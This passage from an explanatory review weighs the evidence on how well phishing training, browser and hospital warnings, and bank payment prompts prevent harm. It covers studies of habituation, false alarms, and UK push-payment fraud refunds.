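In 2021, an ETH Zurich team ran a second Swiss experiment to test which part of embedded training has an effect. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports on 4,554 employees of a Swiss company who each received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Entering login details on the fake site counted as a failure. Some employees saw a training page immediately after failing. Others got a plain email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that another failure would mean compulsory training. A control group never learned that they had failed.

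| After a first failure | Employees who failed at least once | Share who failed again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 31.5% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.9% |
| Deterrent email | 136 | 15.5% |
| Both | 143 | 14.0% |

The deterrent email taught nothing about phishing but worked at least as well as the training page. The difference between them could be due to chance. The team concluded that training works by reminding people that phishing exists, and interviews with 25 employees supported this. Almost none of those who had seen the training page had gone through it. The few who went through it already knew the advice but had still fallen for all three emails, which they blamed on the volume of email and work pressure.

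The evidence for the reminder explanation is good but not conclusive, because the company never sent only a reminder. A message copied to the boss also brings embarrassment and the prospect of a compulsory course, and either could make people more careful.

### Larger gains, but no control group

Some security teams argue that training fails only because employees can skip it. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program with mandatory training. Throughout 2024, the program sent simulated phishing emails to more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies owned by a European holding company. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year. About 70% of the people who failed once never failed again.

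The whole workforce took part in the program, so we can't tell how much the failure rate would have fallen without it. The 31 email templates had failure rates from 0% to 36%, and no employee received the same one twice, so a somewhat easier mix of later emails could have halved the rate without any learning. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many people were on vacation and not reading email. Staff turnover may have hidden some of the benefit, since new hires made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures during hiring periods.

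Tóth and colleagues conclude that the feedback made people 70% less likely to repeat a mistake, but showing this would require a comparison with people who made a mistake and got no feedback. In the first ETH Zurich experiment, which offers a rough comparison, 69% of participants who clicked on one email never clicked on another, although half of all participants got no training and the other half got training that didn't help. Two thirds of the participants also saw warnings, which raised that figure somewhat. Even so, most people who fail one test don't fail another, regardless of what their employer does.

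Compulsory training may still work better than optional training. The 2024 Swiss study tested compulsory training only on people who had failed twice and found no benefit, but only about 20 people in the group it examined had failed twice, too few to detect anything except a huge effect. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm, including an untrained control group. They found that training was ineffective, whether it used lectures alone or lectures combined with interactive exercises.

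Advanced statistics can't always make up for a missing control group. *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that an American university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so there were no untrained clickers to compare them with. One standard method instead compares each employee with his or her own average. By this measure, a click and the lesson after it appeared to cut the chance of clicking on the next email by about 9 percentage points. That drop is an artifact of the method. Someone who clicks on only one email in ten has an average of 10% and doesn't click on the next email, which looks like an improvement even if the lesson taught nothing.

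Using methods designed to avoid this problem, Hydari and colleagues estimated that people who had clicked on one email and received a lesson were 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points *more* likely to click on the next. The estimate varies with how completely the model removes lasting differences between careful and careless employees. Because every click led to a lesson, the estimate can't separate the lesson's effect from that of the click itself.

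### Aiming warnings at the people most likely to click

If some employees are consistently more vulnerable, an employer could give them stronger or more frequent warnings and bother everyone else less. In the university's data, people who had clicked on the previous email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else, and Hydari and colleagues attribute most of that gap to lasting differences between people. But only about one email in eight drew a click, so if a system targeted only the people who had just clicked, roughly three quarters of the next round's clicks would come from people it hadn't targeted.

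Abbasi, Dobolyi and colleagues (2021), in *The Phishing Funnel Model*, combined facts about the user, the threat and the anti-phishing tool to predict how far someone would go with a phishing website, from visiting it to intending to make a transaction. In a 12-month test on 1,278 employees of two organizations, their model correctly predicted visits to the most serious threats 96% of the time. In a further three-month field study, employees protected by the model were significantly less likely to interact with phishing than employees who got standard warnings or protection based on other prediction methods.

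This is encouraging because better targeting improved on standard warnings, which may already have been working. The researchers also estimated that the model saved nearly $1,900 more per employee than other prediction methods. That figure is less reliable because it depends on the cost of a successful attack, which varies enormously between organizations.

### Knowing the rules and remembering them

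The employees in the Swiss interviews knew how to spot phishing but weren't thinking about it when the email arrived. Earlier research cited in the 2024 paper found that the benefit of a phishing exercise lasts around 10 to 30 days. This could explain why the first Swiss experiment, which sent emails about two months apart on average, found no benefit from training, while the second, which sent them every few weeks, found one. The small benefit from monthly exercises in San Diego fits loosely between these results, although the studies measured different things. A warning on the email avoids the problem of forgetting because the employee sees it while deciding whether to click.

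Warnings differ from training in content as well as timing. A warning identifies a particular email as suspicious, which is new information even to an expert, whereas training describes phishing in general. The trials don't separate the effects of timing and content. A general phishing reminder on every email would test timing alone, but almost all of those emails would be harmless, and employees would probably soon stop noticing the reminder.

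## What happens when people see warnings again and again

People may ignore repeated warnings because they have become habituated to them, which can happen even if every warning is correct, or because they have learned to distrust them after false alarms. They may also judge, often reasonably, that the effort of heeding a warning outweighs the benefit.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Changing a warning's appearance should counter habituation, but it won't persuade someone who has learned that the warning is usually wrong. For that person, designers have to cut false alarms. If heeding the warning isn't worth the trouble, designers have to make it easier to heed or stop showing it.

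### Brain scans and a three-week field test

Researchers at Brigham Young University measured habituation directly with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity. In an early study, activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after people had seen a warning only twice, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

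A single session can't show whether attention recovers overnight, so *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) scanned 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with images of ordinary software, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the others changed between viewings, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

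The average number of eye fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail, fell from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, by about 0.4 fixations on average, but by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. Fixations declined more slowly for the changing warnings than for the unchanging ones, by about a third within a day and about a fifth across the week, but changing the warnings did not improve overnight recovery.

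People who look at a warning less may still obey it because they recognize it at once, so the team ran a second experiment that measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store that they believed was independent of the researchers. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions that the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose permissions would let it charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and had warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

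The students saw an average of 4.7 permission screens a day, and about a third of these listed a forbidden permission. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a screen that always looked the same or one that looked different each time. Both groups initially rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% with the unchanging screen and 76% with the changing one, so changing the screen's appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline. Students were also more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without warnings, although this result was barely statistically significant.

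Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned not to believe the warnings. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the same was true of the group with the changing screen, whose adherence fell much less. That is a good argument that habituation caused much of the gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain why adherence in the changing-screen group still fell by 11 points. Those students may have habituated more slowly, stopped believing in the danger or grown tired of looking for replacement apps.

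The benefit might also be smaller for other warnings. Students had to read the list of permissions every time to find the risky ones, so a design that made them look again was especially useful. A browser's phishing warning has much the same message every time, so people who already know it may not need to read it again.

### Distrust after false alarms

In 1984 Shlomo Breznitz argued that each false alarm makes a warning system less credible. Weinberger and Felt apply this idea to browser warnings in *A Week to Remember* (2016). They cite a study of PDF download warnings in which 55 of 120 participants gave desensitization as a reason for ignoring the warning.

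Desensitization could mean either habituation or distrust, and ordinary use rarely shows which, because the warnings people see most often also tend to be the least accurate. An experiment could separate the two by showing two groups the same number of warnings but making more of them false for one group. The studies of security warnings that Vance and colleagues review mostly inferred habituation from how people behaved or from people saying that a warning looked familiar.

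### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Everyone has to spend effort on the advice, while only a few people would have become victims. By his test, advice is worth following only if:

**cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm**

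If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it prevents every case. Herley applies the same reasoning to phishing. If all 180 million American adults online spent a minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage. He had earlier estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or about 33 cents per online adult.

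Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm, and he concluded that roughly 100% of certificate warnings were false alarms. But a person who leaves a site because of a warning never finds out whether an attacker was there, so it would be hard to tell when a warning had prevented harm. Weinberger and Felt believed that false alarms were much more common than attacks, but said that the attack rate was unknown.

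The argument works best against advice that people have to follow all the time. A warning takes effort only when it appears, so its value depends heavily on how often it is correct. For the same 10-hour harm, if five seconds of reading were enough to tell a real threat from a false alarm, reading would be worth the time as long as at least one warning in 7,200 was correct. If the warning doesn't help people tell the difference, heeding it may mean giving up a site they need. If they lose ten minutes that way, heeding the warning is worthwhile only when at least one in 60 is correct.

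Herley's figures also depend on who bears the loss. American rules limited a bank customer's liability for unauthorized transfers to $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days, so most of the harm from phishing fell on banks. Victims of APP fraud can lose far more, as Mr W did.

It is also unclear whether people weigh the pros and cons. Herley shows that ignoring much security advice does little harm on average, but not that people ignore it for that reason. Chrome users respond to certificate warnings so quickly that it looks more like habit. But the habit could still be sensible if people formed it through years of harmless warnings.

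### Drug alerts in hospitals

In hospitals, experts can check whether doctors were right to ignore a warning by reviewing the patient's record afterward. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software checks for problems such as allergies, excessive doses and dangerous combinations. If it finds one, it shows an alert, which the doctor can usually override.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals where decision support software generated 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million medications. Inpatient orders produced an average of 3.2 alerts per medication, and staff overrode 95% of all alerts.

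Many overrides are justified, but the share varies widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The appropriate share was at least 63.4% for drug allergy alerts in every study that measured it, but ranged from 0% to 95% for alerts about interactions between drugs.

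A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that doctors are careless. Between 2019 and 2021, prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pairing of two kinds of blood thinner produced almost half of the alerts. The software also compared drugs over too long a period and didn't use relevant patient information, such as heart test results.

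Doctors at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals overrode fewer alerts but seem to have made more mistakes. They accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011, in a system that already screened out many unimportant ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that reviewers examined 496 overrides and judged 68.2% appropriate. Of the other 158 overrides, 34 raised patients' risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 raised their risk of heart damage. The reviewers drew their sample from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so it may exaggerate the error rate. The two studies' error rates also aren't directly comparable, because one used a pharmacist's recommendation as the standard and the other used a reviewer's judgment.

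Hospitals could therefore remove many alerts without losing much protection. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* estimates that refining 14 alerts and turning off four would eliminate 32% of the irrelevant alerts at the hospital it examined. This projection doesn't show that doctors would pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

A randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides better evidence. The units switched at different times to a system that showed drug interaction alerts only for combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that staff then gave patients 12% fewer high-risk combinations. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) adds that staff monitored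 patients better when they couldn't avoid a risky combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

The trial counted the drugs patients received, which is a much better measure than the override rate, because a hospital can lower its override rate by deleting alerts that everyone ignores, even if no doctor prescribes differently. However, only five of the nine units already had interaction alerts. In the other four, the new system probably added alerts instead of removing them, so the 12% combines the benefits of cutting poor alerts and introducing good ones.

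### Reasons people give at the moment of a warning

Browser users see far fewer warnings than hospital doctors do, and habituation may affect them less. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just seen a real warning, so the answers did not rely on distant memories or imagined situations. People gave many different reasons for heeding or ignoring the warning, depending on the context. Contrary to older research, the survey found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, that kept people from making good decisions.

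This is good evidence that many people have specific reasons for what they do, but weaker evidence against habituation, which Vance and colleagues describe as an unconscious process. Someone who clicks without thinking and then has to explain why may well say the site seemed safe, and may sincerely believe it.

The survey and the app experiment are compatible. The students saw nearly five permission screens every weekday, while most Chrome users in 2014 saw at most one certificate warning a month. Habituation could therefore be a serious problem for frequent warnings but only one of many problems for rare ones.

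### How Chrome rations its warnings

Chrome's designers have tried to keep warnings rare. One way is to remember for longer that a user dismissed a certificate warning, as Firefox already did. Users then see fewer repeat warnings, but anyone who dismissed a warning about a real attack stays exposed for longer.

Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to one of six policies and recorded 1,614,542 warnings over 28 days, after a three-month warm-up. They also measured a "regret rate", the share of people who dismissed a warning but heeded it when it reappeared.

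| How long Chrome remembered a dismissal | Adherence rate | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

The team set a limit of 5 points on the increase it would accept in the regret rate, and chose the one-week policy, which had the highest adherence within that limit. Chrome adopted it in September 2015. Over the next 9.3 million warnings, adherence was 71.8% and the regret rate was 18.2%.

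Weinberger and Felt compare these gains to those from Chrome's 2014 redesign, but adherence may have risen largely because the longer policies removed warnings that people would have dismissed anyway. Under the shortest policy, people heeded about 56 of every 100 warnings and dismissed the other 44. If remembering a dismissal for a week removed 20 of those 44 as repeats, people would heed 56 of the remaining 80, or 70%. That matches the observed rate, even though nobody in this example heeds a warning they would previously have dismissed. Removing 20 pointless interruptions is still useful. The team also hoped it would make people trust the remaining warnings more, but the adherence rates alone can't show whether it did. The rates support Akhawe and Felt's suspicion that Firefox's longer memory explained part of its lead over Chrome.

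Keeping warnings rare was harder for Google when it decided to warn people before they opened any public site without HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. An attacker on the network can read or alter an unencrypted page, but most such pages are presumably not under attack when someone visits them. In 2015 only about 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS, so warning people on all the rest would have interrupted them too often for people to tolerate. By around 2020 the share had reached 95% to 99%, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

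Even a few percent of visits would produce many warnings. Chrome therefore warns about a site only if the user hasn't visited it recently, and it exempts private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. In a trial before the change, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three.

DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced on October 21, 2026, in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, that the warning was on by default for all users. Chrome had previously relied on a "Not Secure" label in the address bar, which people could overlook and which appeared only after the connection had exposed their data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, quotes Google's early figures. In a given week, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning, and fewer than 1% saw three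 or more. Warnings were even rarer on phones. Once a user has allowed a site, Chrome warns again only if they go at least two weeks without visiting it.

These figures show that Google kept the warning rare. They don't include how many people turned back or how many attacks the warning prevented.

From March 15, 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on an authority using a type of cryptographic key called ECDSA P-256, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Site owners can avoid the warning by replacing their certificates before then. If many miss the deadline, Chrome users could see a burst of warnings on sites they have used safely for years.

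## Bank prompts before a payment to a scammer

A customer who sees a bank's prompt is often being persuaded by a scammer, who may be on the phone with them at that moment with an explanation ready. This makes bank prompts different from browser warnings, which have to overcome a person's wish to see a page.

In APP fraud, the customer makes the payment, so the password, phone and fingerprint are all genuine. The usual security checks confirm only that the right person is paying. UK customers lost £460 million to APP fraud in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

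In one type of scam, the customer pays the person they meant to pay, but for something fake, such as a laptop that doesn't exist or a sham investment. In the other, a criminal tricks the customer into paying the wrong person, for example by altering a builder's invoice or posing as the bank. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reproduces industry figures from 2020. Purchase scams made up 64% of cases but only 13% of the money lost, at about £800 each. Altered invoices and payment instructions made up 9% of cases but 35% of the money lost, at about £16,000 each. A prompt that worked only on purchase scams could therefore stop most cases without preventing most of the losses.

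### Coached customers

Which?'s *The Psychology of Scams* draws on interviews with 20 victims of APP fraud, conducted in the summer of 2022. Scammers got them to pay mainly by creating overwhelming urgency and coaching them past the bank's warnings. Many were also exhausted or distracted when the scammer reached them. Susan, 64, was caring for her father, who had just left hospital, when she got a message from someone posing as her daughter. She wondered what the money was for, but decided she couldn't look into it just then and sent about £2,200. She realized she had been scammed only when the scammer asked for another £3,100.

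Interviews with victims show how prompts fail but not how often, because the sample excludes anyone who heeded a prompt and kept their money.

Some features that normally strengthen a prompt become weaknesses when a scammer is coaching the victim. A specific question is usually better than a vague one, but Mr W's caller told him how to answer Starling's questions. A prompt that always looks the same is easy to recognize, but a scammer can learn it too, perhaps by opening an account at the same bank, and then predict it, as Mr C's caller did. Some AI tools now warn people during the phone call itself, so the warning can at least come before the victim is ready to pay.

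Prompts should work better when the victim pays alone than when a scammer stays on the phone to coach them through the payment. Someone buying a nonexistent laptop, for example, may exchange a few messages with the seller and then pay with nobody on the line.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a caller claiming to work for a woman's bank persuades her to move £5,000 to a "safe account".

She opens her app and enters the new payee's name and account number. The app can then run a name check, which compares the name she typed with the name on the receiving account. If the names differ, she sees a message. The caller may tell her that the bank has opened the account under a different name for security.

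When the customer enters the amount, the bank's software scores the payment for risk. If the score is high, the app can display a prompt, ask her questions or offer her a way to stop and check, such as a button to call the bank. These measures all depend on how she responds, and she believes she is already talking to the bank.

After a customer confirms a payment, the bank can hold it without her agreement. A UK law that came into force on October 30, 2024, gives banks longer to do this when they suspect fraud. The delay gives staff time to call her, and gives her time to tell someone else about the payment, which is how Mr C discovered he had been scammed. Bank staff who talked to Frontier Economics described these calls as "breaking the spell". The scammer can prepare her for the call as well as for on-screen warnings, but trained staff can ask follow-up questions.

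The bank can also refuse the payment. A block stops even a customer who completely believes the scammer, unless she pays from another bank. But when the software is wrong, the bank blocks a genuine payment that the customer may urgently need to make.

Once a customer sends a payment, it arrives almost immediately. The receiving bank can then freeze the account if it notices that the account belongs to a "mule", someone who receives and passes on stolen money for criminals. Since October 2024, sending banks have recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund.

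### Confirmation of Payee

The UK's name check, Confirmation of Payee, is particularly well suited to altered invoices. If a criminal has put their own account number on a builder's invoice, the customer enters the builder's name with the criminal's account number, and the app shows that the two don't match. Unlike a general scam warning, this message is about the specific payment, and the customer can call the real builder to check.

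A name check should do little against a purchase scam, because a fake seller can give the name on the account he uses. The check will then show a match, which may reassure the buyer. In the figures that Akesson and colleagues reproduce, scams that send money to the wrong person made up about 22% of cases but 65% of losses, so a name check that worked well against them could save a lot of money. But many of those scams involved impersonation, and a caller can explain away a mismatch.

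The before-and-after evidence is too crude to show how much money the check has saved. The largest banking groups, which handled around 90% of payments, introduced it from 2020. According to Which?, reported APP losses had risen every year since 2016. They reached £583 million in 2021, then fell to £485 million in 2022 and £460 million in 2023. These totals include all the scams the check can't catch, and they cover the pandemic, when people's lives moved online. A useful study would compare only misdirected payments between banks that adopted the check early and banks that adopted it late.

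Later expansions raised the check's coverage to around 99% of transactions on Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers. Frontier Economics thinks much of the check's effect probably came before 2023 because the biggest banks already had it. That is reasonable if the check worked, but criminals may have moved their accounts to firms without it. If they did, the last 10% of coverage could matter more than its size suggests.

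### Buttons and warnings in a simulated app

The best randomized evidence on payment prompts comes from an experiment by Akesson and colleagues, funded by the Open Banking Implementation Entity, which sets UK standards for sharing bank data. They recruited 15,888 UK adults to use a simulated banking app to deal with an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. Of these, 8,958 people completed all three tasks. One request was fraudulent, with clues such as a blurred logo or an email address that didn't match the sender. Participants had an incentive to make the genuine payments and avoid the fraudulent one.

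The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight versions of the app. The standard version had warnings like those banks were already using. Each of the others made one or more of three changes. One change added messages about how much money the customer could lose. Another added prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank. In the third, used in the "targeted" versions, the app asked extra questions about the payment and showed warnings mainly on payments that looked risky.

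| Version of the app | Fraudulent payments made | Genuine payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 57% |
| Standard + loss messages | 18% | 51% |
| Standard + buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Standard + messages + buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Targeted | 23% | 65% |
| Targeted + loss messages | 22% | 67% |
| Targeted + buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Targeted + messages + buttons | 6% | 49% |

As with Google's certificate warning, layout mattered more than wording, and most of the reduction in fraud came from the buttons. In the best version, they helped cut fraudulent payments from 22% to 4%, while loss messages on the standard app cut them by only 4 percentage points. Targeting the warnings without adding buttons made no significant difference to fraud, but it led people to make more of the genuine payments.

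Akesson and colleagues report that the best version, the targeted app with buttons, lowered genuine payments by 7 points, from 57% to 50%. That figure understates how much the buttons reduced genuine payments, because targeting had already raised them to 65%. Adding the buttons to the targeted app lowered fraudulent payments by 19 points and genuine ones by 15.

The loss messages also wore off quickly and had no significant effect when the scam was the third payment. The best version, by contrast, reduced fraudulent payments from 27% to 5% when the scam came first and from 18% to 1% when it came third. These results cover only three payments in one sitting, so they are weak evidence of how customers would respond after seeing the same buttons for years.

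The effect of the messages also varied with the scam. On the standard app, they lowered payments to the fake laptop seller by 8 percentage points, but payments to the fake tax office by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people who fear legal trouble worry less about losing money. The buttons reduced payments in all three scams. With the best version, payments in the laptop scam, the most convincing of the three, fell from 33% to 5%.

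The design results are encouraging, but the experiment left out what makes APP fraud hard to stop. Participants didn't really want the laptop or fear the tax office. The researchers had also told them that some of the payments might not be legitimate, and had chosen scams they could recreate without relying on phone calls. In Mr W's case, the caller would presumably have told him not to press "cancel". A real customer who saves a payment for later can come back and make it the next day, but the experiment ended within the hour. The buttons probably help people who already have doubts and need an easy way to act on them, but it is still unknown whether they help people who have no doubts.

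The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review of existing research. The review favors showing warnings on risky payments, removing them from safe ones and adding clear options to act. This closely matches Akesson and colleagues' results, but the review cites their experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also acknowledges that there is less research on whether such measures work in real-world settings.

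One of its suggestions that does bear on coaching is to show a warning on the online marketplace while someone is still choosing what to buy, before they reach the bank's app. By the time customers enter an account number, they have usually decided to trust the recipient, so an earlier warning would have less trust to overcome. However, the bank doesn't control the marketplace, which would have to agree to show the warning.

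An Irish trial should help separate the effects of advice from those of warnings. Gulesci (2024) registered a plan, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, to test 3,000 people in a simulated app. One group would see general fraud tips just before confirming a payment, another would see tips about the specific type of scam, a third would see a visual warning that they could lose their money, and a fourth would see an ordinary payment screen. Unlike the British experiment, this design includes a group with no added prompt, and it measures genuine and fraudulent payments separately. The registry entry, last updated in January 2025, gives no results.

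### Why an abandoned payment is not a prevented fraud

Banks' published figures come from real customers and real scams, but they rarely include a comparison group. National Australia Bank, for example, has reported the value of payments that customers abandoned after seeing an alert. That total includes scams that the alert stopped, scams that the customer would have backed out of anyway, and genuine payments.

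The rates from the British experiment show how large the difference can be. The detector in the first section flagged 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 genuine ones. If customers responded to each flagged payment as people did in the best version of the simulated app, they would abandon 864 of the fraudulent payments and 4,995 of the genuine ones, 5,859 in all. With the standard app they would have abandoned 702 of the fraudulent payments anyway, so the new design would prevent 162 more frauds, fewer than 3 for every 100 abandoned payments.

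Real customers surely abandon far fewer genuine payments than people who have just heard that some requests may be fake, so the true proportion could be much better than 3%. But it can't be calculated from the total number of abandoned payments, and multiplying that total by the average payment to estimate "money saved" makes the problem worse.

By the same arithmetic, a bank would stop far fewer genuine payments for each fraud prevented if the buttons affected only flagged payments. The best version prevented 18 of every 100 attempted frauds and stopped 7 of every 100 genuine payments. That was worthwhile in the experiment, where a third of the requests were fraudulent. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent and the buttons had the same effect on every payment, then in a million payments they would prevent 180 frauds and stop about 70,000 genuine payments, or nearly 400 for each fraud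 prevented. If the effect were confined to flagged payments, they would prevent 162 frauds and stop about 700 genuine payments, or roughly four for each. Many of those genuine payments would only be late, since a customer who really owes a builder money will usually try again. A bank might well accept that ratio for a £16,000 invoice but not for an £800 laptop.

A randomized trial with real customers would give a direct answer, but Akesson and colleagues explain why one is difficult to run. Fraud is such a small share of payments that a live trial might need many millions of them, and the bank would also have to find out which were fraudulent. Large banks handle that many payments, so the size of the trial is a weaker excuse for them than for outside researchers.

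### Tips that also make people reject genuine messages

Banks also try to reach customers before any payment, with advice on how to spot a scam. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) tested such advice in *Can you spot a scam?*, a study in Kenya, where most people use mobile money and scammers often use text messages. They showed 1,000 people 12 real messages, eight scams and four from banks or phone companies, and asked which were scams. After the first six messages, a randomly chosen half of the participants saw tips that Kenyan companies commonly give, which were to look out for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN or password.

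Without the tips, people correctly classified 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages in the second half. The tips raised accuracy on scams by 8 points but lowered it on genuine messages by 9 points, or by 7 among people paid for correct answers. Overall accuracy barely changed. The tips made people more suspicious and more confident in their answers without clearly improving their discernment, which is how well they tell true from false.

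The companies were partly at fault. Two of the four genuine messages contained one of the features that the tips warned about, and people who had seen the tips were significantly more likely to reject those two. The tips had no such effect on the other two genuine messages. A bank that tells customers to distrust shortened links and then sends them shortened links is teaching them to ignore its messages. If it removed such features from its own messages, the same tips might do more good than harm. But the tips also made people more likely to reject the one scam that had none of the listed features. This suggests that the tips also raised suspicion in general, although a single message is weak evidence.

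The even balance between gains and losses depends on the share of scams, which made up two thirds of the messages in the experiment. If only one message in ten were a scam, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by about 7 points. However, Kubilay and colleagues deliberately chose messages that were hard to classify, so the tips might do less damage to people's judgment of ordinary bank messages. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Ignoring a notice about a new tariff does little harm, but ignoring a real fraud alert or sending a scammer a month's wages could do a lot.

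The participants only classified messages and sent no money. Someone who labels a message as a scam in a survey may still respond to it when it seems to come from a relative in trouble.

### When a warning decides who bears the loss

In the UK, a warning could also determine whether a victim got a refund. Many large banks signed a voluntary code in 2019 that committed them to refunding victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. One exception was for customers who had not taken enough notice of the bank's warnings.

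Banks had a fair argument for this, because customers who always get their money back may stop taking care, a problem economists call moral hazard. A customer who reads an accurate warning and pays anyway also seems more responsible for the loss than one who saw no warning.

Which? objected that the banks were "both judge and jury", since they decided whether their own warnings had been good enough and saved money by deciding that they had. The Financial Ombudsman Service had sided with the victim in about three quarters of the cases it had reviewed since 2019. Those were the cases that victims thought worth pursuing, so the banks' error rate across all refusals was probably lower. The bank TSB had promised in 2019 to refund innocent victims of fraud and was refunding 98% of all fraud cases. It reported no significant change in the amount of fraud that customers claimed for. This is one bank's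 account of its own policy, but it is evidence against moral hazard, the idea that refunds make people reckless.

The exception also gave banks a poor incentive. A warning that fails to stop a payment still saves the bank money if it justifies refusing a refund, so a bank has reason to show warnings widely and keep a record of them, whether or not customers read them.

Under rules that took effect on October 7, 2024, banks and other payment firms must refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, less an optional excess of up to £100. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, whereas the receiving firm previously had little to lose from holding a criminal's account. A firm can still refuse to refund a customer who ignored a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam, but only if ignoring it was grossly negligent and no vulnerability materially affected the customer's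 ability to protect themselves. Victims who ignore a prompt are therefore much less likely to lose their refund than they were before.

### Did making banks pay work better than warning customers?

In July 2026, Frontier Economics estimated that the value of APP scams was 21% lower in the first year of the new rules than in 2023, or £73 million a year. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* adds that the number of scams fell by nearly 35,000. Frontier's rounded count of individual payments fell from about 40,000 a month before the change to 35,000 after it, which would imply about 60,000 fewer a year. Rounding could explain much of the difference, and one scam can involve several payments.

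The evaluation used data from 23 firms that handle about 95% of Faster Payments. It compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to September 2025 and left out the months between, when firms may already have been preparing. It dated each scam by when the customer paid, not by when the bank closed the claim. Recent victims had less time to report scams, so the estimate of losses counts only scams reported within six months. These account for about 80% of the losses reported for the earlier period.

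The refund rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no control group. It looked instead for signs that the rules had caused the fall. The largest reductions were at the firms with the highest fraud rates before the change. Firms that had never signed the voluntary code, and so faced the largest new costs, were more likely to report major new investment. One firm described a review led by its chief executive and called the refund requirement "the main driver behind the investment".

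The interviews are fairly persuasive about why firms spent the money. The pattern of reductions is weaker evidence, because firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to have less in the next even if nothing changes. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the refund rules from that of other measures introduced around the same time. The last expansion of Confirmation of Payee came in October 2024, and the law allowing longer payment delays came into force three weeks after the refund rules. If fraud would have grown without the rules, as Frontier believes, they prevented more than £73 million.

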